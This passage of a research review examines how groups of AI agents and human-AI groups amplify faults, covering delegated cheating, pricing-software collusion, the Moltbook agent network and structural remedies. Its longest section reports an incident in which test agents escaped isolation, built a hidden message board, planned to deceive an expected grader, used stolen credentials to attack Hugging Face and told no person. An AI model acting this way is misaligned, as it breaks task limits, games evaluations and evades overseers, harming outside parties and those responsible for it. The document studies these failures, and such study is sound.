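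These models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are at least a generation old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Competition could also put more honest models at a disadvantage. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a helper after seeing each one's past reports. People preferred dishonest helpers, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

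*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better rather than worse in a game where members of a group risk a shared loss if they contribute too little to a common fund. One possible reason is that an instruction given in advance commits a person to contributing before they can see whether others are holding back. In the die-roll task, by contrast, a vague instruction mostly gave people a way to earn more.

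### Safer driving without taking turns

AI can also change how people treat each other when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet for ten rounds. The cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned more for reaching the other end sooner. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of their speed. If the cars crashed and a driver didn't arrive within 30 seconds, that driver earned nothing for the round.

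Suppose a clear run earns 10 points and leaving the road loses a driver 4 points. Each driver gets 6 points per round if both always swerve, but averages 8 if they take turns swerving. A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because a crash earns 0.

If neither driver gives way, suppose both cars now steer themselves off the road at the last moment and lose 3 points. Two drivers who go straight then get 7 points each. Going straight now earns more than swerving, which earns only 6, whatever the other driver does. The automatic steering has therefore turned the encounter into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drivers go straight and get 7 instead of the 8 they could average by taking turns.

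The researchers compared this steering assistance with automatic braking, which stops the cars once before they meet but leaves the drivers to decide who gives way. Half of the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| Braking | 7% | 32% |
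| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5% | 5% |

The last row suggests that changed incentives aren't the whole explanation. With both kinds of assistance, forcing the cars to steer themselves was slow, so taking turns would still have paid best, but drivers rarely took turns even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers with steering assistance may stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem. Braking assistance made drivers more likely to give way, so not all safety devices harm turn-taking.

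Among pairs who could send messages, steering assistance raised average earnings from 56 to 65 cents per round. Drivers with steering assistance earned more than the pairs who took turns without it, so the invented payoffs above explain why people stopped giving way but not how much they earned. Steering assistance also reduced crashes. But the pairs lost a habit of giving way to each other, which people may value for its own sake. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, however much they earned.

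The habit also matters if the device stops working. In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched off the steering assistance after five rounds and told both drivers. The drivers did not give way significantly more in the remaining five rounds. This is weak evidence of lasting damage, because a small experiment could miss a gradual recovery and these pairs had less time to develop turn-taking.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) used the same game with real and virtual cars, and again no pair with steering assistance took turns. Largely the same researchers ran both experiments, so a test by another team would add more confidence. Both studies paired the same two drivers for ten rounds and gave them the same equipment. On a busy road, drivers meet strangers they may never see again, and only some cars have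 steering assistance. Two people who keep meeting can start or stop taking turns more easily than thousands of strangers can adopt or abandon a shared norm.

Conversations with a chatbot could weaken give-and-take more directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) on sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Sycophantic responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else, and more trusting of the AI. The other person in the conflict would suffer some of the harm even if they had never used the system.

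### What a team talks about

An AI system can influence a discussion even when the participants distrust it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people 40 minutes to solve a puzzle with a voice assistant. They assigned each team an assistant that was either helpful or misleading and sounded either human or robotic.

People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss objects that the assistant had mentioned as objects it hadn't. They also adopted its words. Teams picked up a misleading assistant's terms for minor objects even if they had noticed that it was unhelpful and decided not to trust it.

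Using an assistant's word for an object isn't a fault, but a team has limited time, so what it discusses affects what it overlooks. If an assistant directs everyone's attention to the same few objects, members are more likely to miss the same clue, which would make their errors more correlated. This could happen to the hiring panel if an agent kept mentioning the candidates' universities, even if every member rejected its recommendations.

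The study also found that members of teams with a misleading, human-sounding assistant had poorly matched ideas of how their team was working, while a misleading, robotic-sounding one seemed to bring people together. Zvelebilova and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to treat the robotic voice as an outsider. Only about five teams used each version of the assistant, so this difference is much less certain than the general effect on what teams discussed.

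A larger experiment tested how an AI member's manner affects a group's discussion. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute text discussions. Some groups included one or two AI agents, which the researchers didn't disclose until the end. Agents instructed to be contrarian lowered the quality of the discussion and made people feel less free to speak. Supportive agents improved the quality. People were poor at identifying the agents, and differences in this ability didn't explain the effects.

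The experiment had no condition in which a person played the contrarian, so it can't establish whether AI makes this behaviour more harmful. A contrarian is not necessarily misaligned, since a group that is about to make a mistake needs someone to object. But an agent that challenges people in the wrong way could stop them from raising their own objections.

### Better stories, less variety

In the team experiments, one assistant influenced people who were talking to each other, but a model can also make people's work more alike when they never meet. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked without AI, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers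 had access to AI.

Access to five ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8% and of their usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, by 9%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored lower on a separate creativity test, and the most creative writers gained little.

The stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the average story was 0.9 points closer to the others if its writer could request one AI idea, and 0.7 points closer if the writer could request up to five. These differences are small, but scores for stories written without AI spanned only about eight points. The likely cause is that writers stayed close to the model's suggestions, which resembled one another.

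Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the range of stories shrinks. This narrowing is a property of the whole set of stories, so a researcher can see it only by comparing them. Because the writers worked separately, it arises in the non-interacting baseline, from a source of ideas that they share.

It is less clear whether readers lose overall. A reader who sees only a few stories may prefer the improved ones, while a publisher looking for something unusual may not. The result doesn't contradict the greater variety found in networks that mixed people and agents, because here everyone with access to AI used the same model.

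### From one session to a large population

These experiments measured people during their contact with AI or soon afterwards. Glickman and Sharot don't establish how long the bias they induced lasts. The driving experiment followed people after the assistance had ended, but only for five short rounds. Claims about lasting changes in honesty, taste or social norms therefore go beyond what these studies measured. Yasseri and colleagues point out that much of the research on people and machines involves one person and one system, so applying it to large groups often requires inference.

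The effect is likely to be larger when many people use the same model, because they all pick up the same bias, whereas biases picked up from many different human advisers can partly cancel out. Köbis and colleagues make a related argument about dishonesty, that cheap and accessible AI agents will lead people to delegate more tasks and so increase the total amount of cheating.

But people who learn a bias from an AI might not pass it on to colleagues who don't use the AI. In the all-human version of the face experiment, people didn't pick up the five-point lean in other people's answers. By the last block, though, people who had worked with the model had a lean of about 11 points, and a stronger lean might spread where a weaker one didn't. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth stage, in which they show these people's answers to new participants who never see the model. Collecting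 some of those answers immediately and others a week later would also show how long the bias lasts.

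## Observations of deployed systems: prices, platforms and incidents

In experiments, researchers can compare a group with its own members tested alone, but only on tasks designed for the purpose. Deployed systems do real work, but they aren't set up to allow that comparison. The nearest thing to an experiment comes from German petrol stations, some of which began setting prices with software while their closest rivals didn't.

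### Petrol stations with and without pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on margins, the difference between a station's fuel price and its fuel cost.

The most useful comparison is among local markets with exactly two stations. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins didn't change when only one of the two stations adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from it. If a station normally makes 8 cents a litre (an invented figure), a 28% rise adds about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

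Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. They rose only where two users of the software competed with each other, so the cause was probably weaker competition. Each program served the station that bought it, and drivers paid higher prices. Judged by harm to outsiders, this looks like an emergent fault, because a researcher who studied one adopting station, either without a rival or with one that didn't use the software, would have found no rise in margins.

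Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software, because no public record shows when stations adopted it. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. But a new manager could also change how a station sets prices, and the method would miss a station whose software priced much as its manager had. Random mistakes would tend to hide an effect of the software, while a mistake linked to competition, such as counting a station as an adopter because it had stopped fighting a price war, could exaggerate it.

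Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and those that expected higher margins may have been more likely to do so. Assad and colleagues therefore based their estimate on the variation in adoption that could be predicted from decisions by each brand's headquarters. This method assumes that those decisions affected a station's margin only through the software, which would be false if a brand also negotiated cheaper fuel in the same year. But cheaper fuel should also have raised margins at the brand's stations without competitors, and those margins didn't rise.

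The study can't show what the programs did or what their owners wanted. A manager could have set the software never to undercut the station across the road, in which case the higher prices would be a human decision. In a later summary, Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

### Why two programs might stop undercutting each other

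A simulation by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) offers one explanation. Two learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each tried different prices, recorded the profits, and came to favour the price that had earned the most after a given pair of recent prices. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. A price cut therefore brought a short gain followed by a period of low profits.

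Suppose two stations each earn 15 a day at a high price and 10 a day at the competitive price. A station that undercuts its rival earns 20 a day until the rival responds. The rival then matches the cut for two days before both go back to the high price. If the rival responds after one day, undercutting earns $20+10+10=40$ over three days, compared with 45 for keeping the high price. If the rival takes three days to respond, undercutting earns $60+20=80$ over five days, compared with 75.

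So a program gains by undercutting a slow human manager, which keeps prices low, but it would lose money by undercutting another quick program. This could explain why both German stations had to adopt. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model. In the model, programs change prices much more often than sellers replace their programs, so choosing a program commits a seller to a way of responding. In every equilibrium, at least one seller earns at least close to a monopolist's profit.

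*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) simulated markets of two sellers with several kinds of learning algorithm. Prices stayed above the competitive level only when both sellers used one particular kind. With every other combination, they ended near the competitive level. It would therefore help to know whether neighbouring German stations had bought the same product, which can't be determined from their pricing patterns alone.

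When Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models as pricing agents, those running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, so a company could change what its customers pay by rewording an instruction that doesn't mention competitors.

People can also undo the effect. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In one version, prices were higher at first but fell as participants gained experience. Some overrode the algorithm, others undercut its prices, and fewer people used it over time. As in the road game, people took advantage of a predictable program, and here that helped buyers. The study describes its result as a possible lower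 bound on the risk, since companies that expected an algorithm to keep prices high would have more reason to adopt it and not override it.

### A social network for AI agents

Researchers can measure petrol prices, but they couldn't see what the programs were doing. Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Anyone can read what the agents write there, but there is no comparable outcome to measure.

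*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of activity, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Within days, the agents' posts described governments, economies and religions. But only 4.1% of the connections between agents went both ways, and Zhang and colleagues classed 88.8% of the comments as shallow.

The average agent wrote about 13 comments in that time, on a site with thousands of other agents, so few of its connections were likely to be mutual. Reciprocity also varies across human networks. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds mutual exchange unusually low for a communication network, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that many human social media networks also have limited reciprocity.

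Low reciprocity matters because a group can only add to its members' faults if the members influence each other. An agent that posts once and never reads the replies writes much the same text as it would alone. Much of Moltbook may therefore be closer to a baseline of non-interacting agents than to a society, although readers see all the posts on one page and could easily mistake them for a conversation.

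Votes are another possible route for influence. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Agents in the song experiment also favoured songs that were popular early. That experiment was run more than once, but Moltbook has run only once, so nobody can tell which posts agents would have liked anyway and which succeeded because they happened to get early votes.

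### Harmful posts and who objects to them

Zhang and colleagues found that posts attacking or manipulating other agents drew six times as much engagement as normal posts. Social engineering, which relies on persuasion, made up 31.9% of the attacks, while prompt injection, which plants instructions for another agent to follow, made up 3.7%.

The sixfold figure is worrying if a community shouldn't reward attacks on its members. But it doesn't show that the agents approved of the posts, because comments warning others about an attack also count as engagement. The attackers may also have written their posts to attract attention. A fairer test would show the same posts to copies of the agents that can't see votes or comments, and check whether they still respond more to the attacks than to other posts.

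Studies disagree about whether the agents enforce norms on each other. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the agents almost never used downvotes and that an agent's reputation score was only weakly related to the quality of its posts. It found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they enforced norms by objecting in comments, even in communities other than their own.

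Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as enforcement. An objection in a comment doesn't remove a harmful post or its votes, so harmful posts could spread unchecked even on a site with many objectors. In Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy, agents could likewise object without changing the plan.

*MoltNet* also found that hostile comments early in a thread were followed by more hostility later, though agents rarely escalated a personal quarrel and usually just stopped replying. The hostility could have spread from agent to agent, or some topics could provoke it in every agent that reads about them. Topic is less able to explain another finding, that agents posted more after a post did well and their later posts moved away from the character described in their profiles. If an agent's owner chose that character, rewards from other agents were drawing the agent away from what its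 owner wanted.

### The people behind the accounts

All of these findings depend on who decided what the agents wrote. Because people set the agents up and write their instructions, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* recommends treating the site as a hybrid system of people and AI. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, warns that some content may come from people or simple bots posing as agents.

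A post that announces a new religion and asks other agents to join might come from an agent told only to take part, from an agent whose owner asked for something strange, or from a person typing the words directly. The post looks the same in all three cases, but only the first would be evidence that agents develop religions by themselves.

What people tell their agents to do also affects what counts as misalignment on the site. If an agent tries to swindle other agents because its owner told it to, it is doing what its owner wants, although it violates most other standards. A count of scam posts therefore reflects how some people use agents at least as much as how agents behave. Researchers would need each agent's instructions to separate the two, and the public record doesn't include them.

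This makes Moltbook a hybrid group, but it is harder to study than the groups in the mixed experiments because researchers don't know which members are people. In those experiments, researchers knew but hid this from the participants.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, investigators could see much more clearly what a group of agents was doing and why. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program using one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

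Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organisation METR and one at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. Its statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so the developer itself says the group failed this standard.

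The group began on July 8, when one agent realised that it could leave text for others in the internal service they all used to install software. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it posted a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By July 13, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

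Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They could have passed by submitting those answers, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had found each one. OpenAI had no such check. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how that grader worked.

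This is a correlated error with serious consequences. The agents ran on just two models and had read the same paper, so many of them would probably have made the mistake alone. The message board probably reinforced it. The agent that started the board told its successor, as an established fact, that the grading was strict, and the successor later organised much of the work. Agents on the board also warned newcomers not even to look at the answers, because they thought looking would disqualify them.

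### How the attack spread, and who objected

The successor, which had a much larger budget for its task than the founder had, assigned work to hundreds of other agents. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the successor.

At first, about 20% of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That share rose to over 90% after one agent showed on July 11 that it could get data out of the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier labeled 97 of them as wanting information about the grader, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others. Most agents therefore seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for their own task, although the investigators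 didn't have time to check the labels closely.

Seeing others take part also made the attack easier for agents to justify. One agent acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope, then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. Many others recognised that they were breaking the rules, but this rarely stopped them.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it wasn't entitled to. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The second agent appears to be the one that had found the stolen credentials. So the group could enforce a rule on its members, but it applied the rule only to one email in a much larger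 attack.

None of the agents told a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. The agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task or saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns instead to the message board, whose readers were already involved. The agents in the DeepMind maths experiment objected much more often, but they had a public board and a place to file bug reports.

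### Would one agent have done the same?

Some of the behaviour clearly came from individual agents. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to break through its internet restrictions in May, before any message board existed, because it couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. Another agent that month used someone else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common during the training of the main model behind the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

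Even the habit of looking for other agents came from how individual agents were trained. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training had improvised their own channels instead of using it, and training reinforced this too. A test of one agent might have revealed the habit, but only if the tester had left traces of other agents for it to find.

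The group added scale and also did some things that a single agent couldn't. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from its own grading. Agents on the message board that were near the end of their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but show the others something about the grading. One reluctant agent agreed after another told it that its score was already lost and that its sacrifice would help hundreds. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

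The evidence therefore suggests that the group worsened a fault its members already had, judged by whether they stayed within the assigned task, but nobody can say by how much. The jump from 20% to over 90% followed a discovery that made the attack far more useful. A lone agent that made the same discovery might have used it too, so the apparent contagion may have another explanation. Agents with bigger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, and they had longer to find both the message board and other ways to cheat.

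A direct test would give the same model the same impossible tasks, first without a message board and then with one. Vaid's coding experiments made this kind of comparison for a different model. It is no longer possible for the main model in the attack, because OpenAI deactivated that model and restricted access to it, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This shows how much a single agent's surroundings matter, but the test didn't vary whether other agents were present.

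The investigation had other limits. The transcripts ran to millions of tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch any of them lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the removals they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

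### People who could have stopped it, and one who did

People as well as agents played a part in this incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced it to agents that were using the shared software service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service crashed on July 4, and OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these events among several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

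OpenAI says the incident responders didn't realise at the time how important the messages were. They treated the problem as a software vulnerability, and fixing it didn't remove the agents' reasons for communicating. Hugging Face, which saw the activity on its end, cut off the agents' access on July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems six days later.

The UK AI Security Institute has described a case in which a software project's maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused harmful code. Hemmatian and colleagues expect such human gatekeepers to become central to human-AI groups, because a network of agents may be able to affect the outside world only through a few people. A gatekeeper can stop a harmful change without understanding what the whole group is doing, as long as they recognise that the change shouldn't go in.

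This gives less protection when agents can try many gatekeepers. Suppose each maintainer rejects harmful code 95% of the time. If agents send it to 20 independent projects, the chance that all 20 reject it is about 36%. Agents may also disguise what they send. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private project and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The agents could also bypass some gatekeepers, because stolen credentials gave them access without anyone's approval.

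### What a list of incidents leaves out

One maintainer's refusal doesn't show how often people stop harmful code, nor does one attack show how often groups of agents commit crimes. Both cases became known because they were unusual. Nobody files an incident report when a group of agents finishes its work without trouble, or when a maintainer approves a harmful change without noticing.

Even a long list of incidents can mislead if we don't know how many cases had no incident. Suppose a company runs 900 groups of agents and 100 single agents, and knows of eight serious incidents involving groups and two involving single agents. The groups had four times as many incidents, but they were safer, because only 0.9% of them had an incident, compared with 2% of the single agents.

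The published data on the OpenAI incident have this gap too. OpenAI chose the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for use of the message board or signs of the attack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most about 6% of the total. We could judge much better whether contact made the difference if we knew how many of the others cheated alone, gave up honestly or never noticed the board.

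The petrol study has fewer of these problems, because it covers stations where nothing happened as well as those where margins rose. But the researchers still had no access to the programs themselves, which they could otherwise have tested alone and against each other. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations of AI incidents to establish whether agents colluded, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Answering the last two questions would require investigators to run the model again, so a developer would have to keep it available to them after an incident.

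## Changing who is in the group and how its members are connected

German petrol stations that used pricing software earned higher margins only when their nearest rival also used it, and OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face after finding a way to exchange messages. A different neighbour in the first case, or a missing connection in the second, might have changed the outcome without any change to the software. A structural lever is a change to a group's membership, connections, timing, roles or rules rather than to the model.

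Researchers have tested several ways of changing a group's membership and connections, and each blocks a different way for faults to grow. Most of the tests measured whether a group found the right answer or cooperated, not whether it followed a moral rule or a developer's specification. A change that makes a group more accurate may have no effect on a prejudice that all its members share.

### Members who make different mistakes

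Pooling opinions removes little error if the members all make the same mistakes, so one remedy is to choose members who make different ones. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical diagnosis. The study used 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals work on cases with known answers. Physicians had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases, and the researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

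The physicians and models didn't see each other's answers. A program combined their ranked lists of diagnoses, giving a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. It weighted the points by accuracy on a separate set of cases. All physicians shared one weight, and each model had its own.

Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights, and each ranks the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, second. Their first choices are pneumonia, heart failure and asthma. A first choice gets one point and a second choice gets half a point, so the clot wins with one and a half points even though every member's first choice was wrong. If two of the three had put pneumonia first, it would have won with two points. The method works as long as members' wrong answers are spread across different options.

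A physician combined with a model did better than either alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician to the models still improved the results. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. The models, in turn, listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician missed, but in only 17% to 32% of those that a group of five missed. A physician and a model that were both wrong were less likely to have chosen the same wrong diagnosis than two models that were both wrong.

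This experiment measured a baseline in which the members never interacted, so it can't show what would happen if the physicians read the models' lists before answering. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they measured are probably an upper bound on those in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

They also did not test fairness. They cite evidence that language models repeat false beliefs about race and medicine. If some physicians hold the same beliefs, pooling may not correct those beliefs.

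The weights may explain why these groups made better use of their strongest members than Pappu and colleagues' teams, which gave every agent an equal vote. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally improved the group slightly. But calculating the weights requires past cases with known answers, which a hiring panel rarely has.

### How different the models really are

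Buying models from several companies is cheaper than hiring more physicians, but it may add less diversity than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models that answered the same 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

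Models from the same company had slightly more similar errors, but accuracy mattered more in the first dataset. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. For two models from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Replacing weaker models with better ones could therefore make a group's remaining errors harder to remove by voting.

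Some of this agreement may have little to do with how the models were built. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer also count as sharing an error. People's errors overlap as well. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer without AI help were right 68% of the time, and simulated committees of them were right 71% of the time. If the members' errors had been independent, the committees would have been right 76% of the time. Zöller and colleagues' comparison is therefore more useful for choosing members, because in it, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors did from each other.

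Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If each firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant underrated by one model is more likely to be underrated by the others than the variety of models suggests.

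### A little randomness in the right place

A group can also get stuck because its members make only changes that help immediately. Hemmatian and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), who placed bots in networks of people working on a colouring problem, in which neighbours must choose different colours. Bots that acted slightly at random and held central positions helped the people solve the problem.

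In an invented version, six people sit in a ring and each chooses red or blue. Their choices, in order, are red, blue, red, red, blue, blue. The third and fourth players clash because both chose red, and the fifth and sixth clash because both chose blue. If any one of these four switched, that player would stop clashing with one neighbour but start clashing with the other. Both clashes therefore remain if players switch only when it reduces the number of clashes.

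Now suppose the fourth player is a bot that occasionally switches at random. When it turns blue, the fifth player clashes with both neighbours and switches to red, which solves the problem. The bot helped without needing to know the solution. But a bot that switched often would soon break the solution again, so the amount of randomness matters.

These bots were simple programs with no views to promote, but a language model in a central position could also spread its own biases, as the AI examiner did at the hub of its panel. Randomness can be too weak to help a group that conforms strongly. It reduced bias among Okawa's investment agents but made little difference in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments.

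### Fewer connections

When everyone in a group is in contact with everyone else, a mistake can spread before anyone has found a better answer. Suppose 16 people stand in a ring and pass new ideas only to their two neighbours. An idea takes eight rounds to reach everyone, compared with one round if all 16 are in direct contact. The delay gives the others time to work on alternatives.

Whether the delay helps depends on the problem. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research on people by Mason and colleagues (2008), in which dense networks did best on easy problems, where each improvement leads towards the best solution and copying it quickly helps everyone. Sparser networks did better on harder problems, where improvements often lead to a solution that isn't the best, because the group kept a wider range of options. The best network also depends on how members learn. According to Barkoczi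 and Galesic (2016), networks that spread information quickly work better when members copy the majority than when they all copy the best performer.

Hemmatian and colleagues cite a finding by X. Shen and colleagues (2025) that moderately sparse connections work best for groups of language models. Sparse connections can't solve the problem in every case, because half of the models in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* came to believe false claims however the researchers connected them. If each conversation strengthens a false belief, having fewer partners may only slow the process.

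Removing connections can also isolate members from others who would correct them. Huang and colleagues (2025), also cited in the review, found that AI agents who mainly connect with others that share their values form insular clusters, and that a mix of values improved performance up to a point. A designer who wants less conformity should therefore consider which connections to remove as well as how many. For example, cutting contact between physicians and AI agents would leave each group only with colleagues who make similar mistakes.

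### An AI that chooses the connections

McKee and colleagues (2023) used an AI planner to change the ties between people while they played a game. Hemmatian and colleagues report that these changes raised cooperation.

A simple calculation shows how connections can have this effect. Suppose each player has four neighbours, and half of all players cooperate. Each cooperator gives up 1 point per neighbour, and each neighbour gains 3. In a random network, two of a player's neighbours cooperate on average, so a cooperator gains 6 points and gives up 4, ending with 2, while a non-cooperator ends with 6. Now suppose a planner rearranges the ties so that three of each cooperator's neighbours cooperate, but only one of each non-cooperator's does. Under the same rules, cooperators then end with 5 points and non-cooperators with 3.

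The planner prevents agents that each serve their own user well from together producing a bad result for everyone, but it does so by giving one system influence over the whole group. A planner with the wrong goal affects every member, including those who never deal with it directly, whereas a biased adviser misleads the people who consult it. Members would also struggle to notice the planner's mistakes, because they can't see how the group would have done with different ties.

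A planner can work as intended and still have a bad goal. Sellers who work together to keep prices high count as cooperating by the planner's measure, but their customers pay more. A planner that isolates people who contribute little could also cut off those who can't afford to contribute. A rising rate of cooperation doesn't show who benefits, so the planner's designers would have to check that separately.

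### Judging first and talking later

Members can keep the benefits of contact if they form their own opinions first. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), also cited in the review, found that when people see each other's judgments, their opinions become more alike, the group's error rises and people grow overconfident.

Suppose five panel members each have an independent 70% chance of being right. If they write down their answers before talking, the majority answer is right 84% of the time. If they all hear one member's answer first and go along with it, the panel is right only 70% of the time. Early choices came to dominate the song recommendations by influencing later ones, and recording the answers first prevents the same kind of influence.

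Members may still need to talk, because some have evidence that others lack. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a finding by Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) that gradually adding connections between members can work better than any fixed network. With this approach, members first explore on their own and then pool what they have found.

AI agents can even do better without discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report that debates among copies of one model amplified errors instead of correcting them. On hard tests, the debating groups often did worse than a single agent working alone. Copies have little new information to offer each other, so groups whose agents are different models or have different evidence could gain more from discussion.

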